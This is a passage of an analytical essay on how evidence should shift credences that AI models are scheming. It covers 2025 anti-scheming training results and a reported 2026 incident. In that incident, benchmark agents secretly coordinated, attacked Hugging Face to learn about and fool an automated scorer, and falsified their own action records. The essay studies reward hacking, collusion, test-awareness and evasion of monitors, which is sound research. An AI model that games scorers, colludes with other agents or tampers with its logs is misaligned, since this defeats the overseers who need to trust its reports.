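| 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.4% | 51 |
| 10 | 9.2% | 90.9% | 82 |
| 100 | 50.3% | 99.0% | 49 |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 99.99% | 1 |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 widens the gap, because it raises the colleague's estimate a lot while the engineer's stays low. A ratio of 100 only returns the gap to its original size. Bringing the two estimates within one percentage point of each other takes a ratio of about 9,700. Four independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 10 each would be enough, as would 97 with a ratio of 1.1 each.

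They may agree on what to do long before that. If both would delay releasing a model once their credence in scheming passed 5%, the colleague would delay it without any new evidence, and the engineer would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5.2. A ratio of 10 would therefore lead both to delay, although their credences would still differ by 82 percentage points.

### Disagreement about the ratio

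All this assumes that the engineer and the colleague interpret the evidence in the same way. Suppose a model obviously breaks the rules. The colleague takes this as a sign of hidden aims and gives it a likelihood ratio of 5. The engineer thinks a schemer would have been more careful and gives it a ratio of 0.5. The colleague's credence rises to 83% and the engineer's falls to 0.5%, so the same event increases their disagreement.

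Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence polarises two people about a hypothesis exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower credence and above 1 for the other. Both people can be rational. In one of their examples, two polling experts learn which candidates have won their parties' primaries. One expert thinks the first party has chosen its weaker candidate, and lowers her credence that it will win the election from 42% to 33%. The other thinks it has chosen its stronger candidate, and raises his from 58% to 67%.

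People can even disagree about the ratio for scheming when they agree about how likely each kind of model was to misbehave. Suppose a certain kind of rule-breaking has a 20% probability if the model is a schemer, 20% if it seeks reward for its own sake, and 0.2% if it is aligned. Two people both put the probability of scheming at 1%, but one thinks the model is otherwise probably aligned, while the other thinks it otherwise probably seeks reward:

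| Prior on scheming | Prior on reward-seeking | Prior on alignment | Ratio for scheming | Posterior on scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 90% | 10 | 9.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 9% | 1.1 | 1.1% |

The probability of the evidence if the model is *not* scheming is an average over the alternatives to scheming, weighted by how likely each one was before the evidence. The likelihood ratio for a broad hypothesis like "not scheming" therefore depends partly on the prior.

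More data may not resolve such disagreements. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning* that even vanishingly small uncertainty about how signals relate to the truth can leave people with substantially different beliefs after unlimited evidence. For example, a model might pass 97% of a very long series of tests, after which further tests would barely change anyone's estimate of its pass rate. If the engineer thinks a 97% pass rate is twice as likely for an honest model, and the colleague thinks it is twice as likely for a schemer, their credences that the model is a schemer will settle at about 0.5% and 67%.

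### "Non-canonical" probabilities

In February 2026, an online essay applied these worries to catastrophes that have never happened. Its author calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence, would all give it about the same value. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it. The author argues that P(doom) is not canonical, even for an ideal Bayesian with unlimited computing power.

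The main reason evidence may fail to outweigh the prior is what the essay calls evidential screening. A framework that predicts disaster and one that predicts safety can both account for the history of AI so far. Another year without a catastrophe is about equally likely under both, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the prior odds hardly change.

The prior odds, in turn, depend on how each framework describes the world. The essay's examples are Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and Yudkowsky, who answered with a parable about an asteroid. The author treats each framework as a programming language and gives shorter programs more weight, as the universal prior does. A story in which a deceptive AI causes disaster may be short in one language and long in the other. The invariance theorem limits how much the two lengths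 can differ, but the limit may be very large.

We can put a simplified version of the argument into numbers. Suppose the pessimistic hypotheses give a probability of doom of *p*_high and the optimistic ones give *p*_low. One framework favours the pessimistic hypotheses by at least 2^*k* to 1 after counting the evidence, and the other favours the optimistic ones by at least as much. Their overall estimates must then differ by at least

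$$(p_{\text{high}}-p_{\text{low}})\,\frac{1-2^{-k}}{1+2^{-k}}$$

If *p*_high is 50% and *p*_low is 1%, the gap is at least 16 percentage points when *k* is 1, and almost the full 49 when *k* is 10.

The author adds that evidence can move the frameworks in opposite directions. If a new model finds many security flaws, for example, one side might see a more dangerous AI and the other a better tool for defence. The gap would then follow a random walk instead of closing steadily. The engineer's and the colleague's odds differ by a factor of 99. If each piece of evidence changed that factor by 7% and always brought them closer, they would agree after about 66 pieces. If 45% of the pieces pushed them apart, they would need about 660 on average, and if most pieces did, they would probably never agree.

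The essay also raises a problem with defining existential catastrophe. If the definition requires a "permanent" loss of humanity's potential, nobody can confirm one by watching for a limited time, since people might recover later. A forecaster can avoid this problem by asking about an event with a deadline, such as whether AI will kill more than 10% of people by 2050.

### The asteroid reply

One reader replied by imagining an Earth-sized planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see a Moon-sized object heading straight for them. They have no past cases to count, but they know enough physics to be confident of extinction. The reader thinks we are in a similar position with AI. We can observe a great deal about algorithms, economics and politics, and people who argue about AI doom constantly appeal to this evidence. An ideal reasoner could use it to overcome any reasonable prior,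 or even simulate a million civilisations as they built superintelligence.

The author answered that the meteor would be a new event caused by a known mechanism. The inhabitants agree about gravity, whereas people disagree about how an AI catastrophe would come about. Large amounts of data don't help if both sides predicted them. Unlimited computing power doesn't help either, because an ideal reasoner would still have to weigh every possible world that fits the observations so far.

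The author is right that two people who start with opposite priors will continue to disagree if the evidence hardly favours either side. This is a modest result that follows directly from Bayes' rule. The author also makes three controversial assumptions about the world: that existing evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, that real frameworks resemble programming languages which reverse the order of simplicity, and that a large share of new evidence pushes people apart. The example of Bostrom and Yudkowsky does little to support these assumptions, since the author acknowledges that Bostrom's paper considers probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 99% instead of defending one.

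The essay also does not fully explain updates in opposite directions. As its appendix notes, the likelihood ratio between two precise models is the same in every language. Changing the language can reverse the direction of an update only for broad groups of models, by changing the weights within each group. The two people who disagreed about reward-seeking are an example. People could reduce such disagreements by stating narrower hypotheses.

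The reader is right that evidence doesn't have to come from past catastrophes. For an AI model that already exists, the weights would give a reasoner with unlimited computing power the discriminating evidence that the author says is missing. But people can't do that calculation, and forecasters' failure to converge after months of argument suggests that the author is closer to the truth about human reasoners.

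### Stress tests in 2025

The essay's pessimism about evidence is justified if recent AI behaviour is nearly as likely whether a model is scheming, wants high scores for their own sake, or is aligned.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of training meant to prevent scheming. They measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in more than 180 environments unlike those used in the training. The training reduced the rate of these actions from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model.

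The fall from 13% to 0.4% is a 32-fold improvement. We should expect something like it if the training made the model more honest, but just as much if it made the model better at recognising tests. After the training, the model's written reasoning mentioned more often that it was being tested. The model took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. They therefore couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. Someone who takes that possibility seriously should hardly change their odds of scheming because of this result.

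The dependence on awareness is more informative and counts somewhat against alignment, because an aligned model should behave much the same whether or not it detects signs of being watched. It does little to distinguish scheming from reward-seeking, since reward-seeking also favors better behavior when the model detects signs of being graded. A less worrying explanation is that the phrase "this is a test of honesty" simply acts as a reminder of the rule the model should follow.

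### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case so far happened outside any test of scheming. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, and each was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

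The agents' instructions allowed only one way of completing each task, and perhaps 30–40% of the tasks could not be completed that way. The agents had already found a method of producing the right answers, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer so that they could fool it. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. One comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes its account of an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

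This is very strong evidence that these models were not reliably aligned. We would also expect it from models that had learned to pursue a passing score by any available means. It is less clear that we would expect it from schemers, because a schemer waiting for a chance to gain power would have little reason to reveal itself by attacking another company over a benchmark.

Some of the agents did try to deceive. At least 20% of those in the investigators' dataset showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some entries, though only in small experiments. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. They also showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which a scorer or a human investigator could have read. Cotra (2026) says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised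 me* that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term, but could easily have hidden more if they had focused on human investigators.

Many agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others cheat. A simple reward-seeker, which cares only about its own score, wouldn't do this unless it had already given up on its task, as some may have. A schemer might take that risk, since Carlsmith's definition of scheming includes seeking power for other AIs. But a researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which could explain this behaviour without any long-term plan.

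These are rough judgements of how probable each observation was:

| Observation | If scheming | If reward-seeking | If aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far fewer covert actions after training (2025) | High, if the model recognises tests | High | High |
| Better behaviour when aware of a test (2025) | High | High | Low |
| Large-scale cheating and hacking for a passing score (2026) | Low to moderate | High | Very low |
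| Risking their own tasks to help others cheat (2026) | Moderate | Low, unless training encouraged it | Very low |
| Little effort to hide the attack from people (2026) | Low | High | Does not apply |

Bad news about alignment can therefore be evidence against scheming. Suppose someone starts with credences of 10% in scheming, 30% in reward-seeking and 60% in alignment, and thinks an attack like this had probabilities of 5%, 50% and 0.5% under the three hypotheses. Their credence in scheming falls to about 3%, while their credence in reward-seeking rises to 95%. Their credence that the model is misaligned rises from 40% to 98%.

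This applies to the models that took part. For future models, the incident might reasonably raise someone's credence in scheming, because it shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale towards aims their developers didn't choose. Cotra thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. In late August 2026, she considered it likely that leading models would be capable of this within six months. The attack alone doesn't establish this forecast about capabilities or the conjecture about motives.

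### How far to trust the incident reports

The evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, and a capable schemer could leave misleading reasoning behind. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of this material, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. They found that it often accepted the agents' point of view too readily, and couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The agents' apparent lack of interest in hiding from people is therefore weaker evidence against scheming than it would be if people had read all the transcripts.

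Other incidents came to light over the following weeks. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that Anthropic disclosed three attacks by its Claude models on other organisations' systems, that Meta disclosed a similar attack by one of its models, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 unexpectedly attacked a real target during a British government safety test. The article suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have accidentally trained their models to be better at hacking.

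If that is right, the incidents share a cause, and we shouldn't count them as independent evidence. We also hear only about incidents that someone notices, which leaves out any schemer that hid successfully. A list of clumsy attacks is therefore a poor guide to how common careful ones are.

### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

The February essay recommends that people who disagree look for events that would come before a catastrophe, and agree in advance whether each one would raise or lower their estimates of the risk. One example is an AI illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. Agreeing beforehand would stop each side from interpreting the result to suit itself. However, reward-seekers and schemers might both want computing resources, so this example would distinguish safe AI from dangerous AI better than it would distinguish reward-seekers from schemers.

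To distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer, developers could look for cases where a high score now would reduce the model's influence later. The first model should take the score, while a schemer should give it up if doing so would protect its goals or gain it power. The test fails if the model suspects the opportunity is fake, a weakness shared by other behavioural tests.

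Investigators could also ask where the behaviour came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, where two of the Hugging Face investigators work, says a full investigation should find out whether agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If investigators could trace the cheating to tasks that rewarded it, reward-seeking would become a more likely explanation than scheming. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions about worse behaviour and training from the Hugging Face investigation.

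Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, could provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model's outward behavior. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included examining the model's internal workings and its training data. The fourth team, which could only interact with the model, failed.

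Suppose researchers build a detector that flags 90% of the schemers they deliberately created and 0.9% of honest models. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 100, so it would raise the engineer's credence in scheming from 1% to about 50%. If the detector raises no alarm, the colleague's credence would fall from 50% to about 9%.

But a detector that works on deliberately created schemers may not work on ones that arise naturally. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that it does, and that otherwise it flags natural schemers no more often than honest models. An alarm would still have a likelihood ratio of about 50 and would raise the engineer's credence to 34%. A clear result would lower the colleague's credence only to about 36%. Doubt about the detector therefore removes most of the value of a clear result, but weakens an alarm much less. To reassure the colleague, researchers would need evidence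 that the detector also works on natural schemers, which they can't get until they have found some natural schemers.
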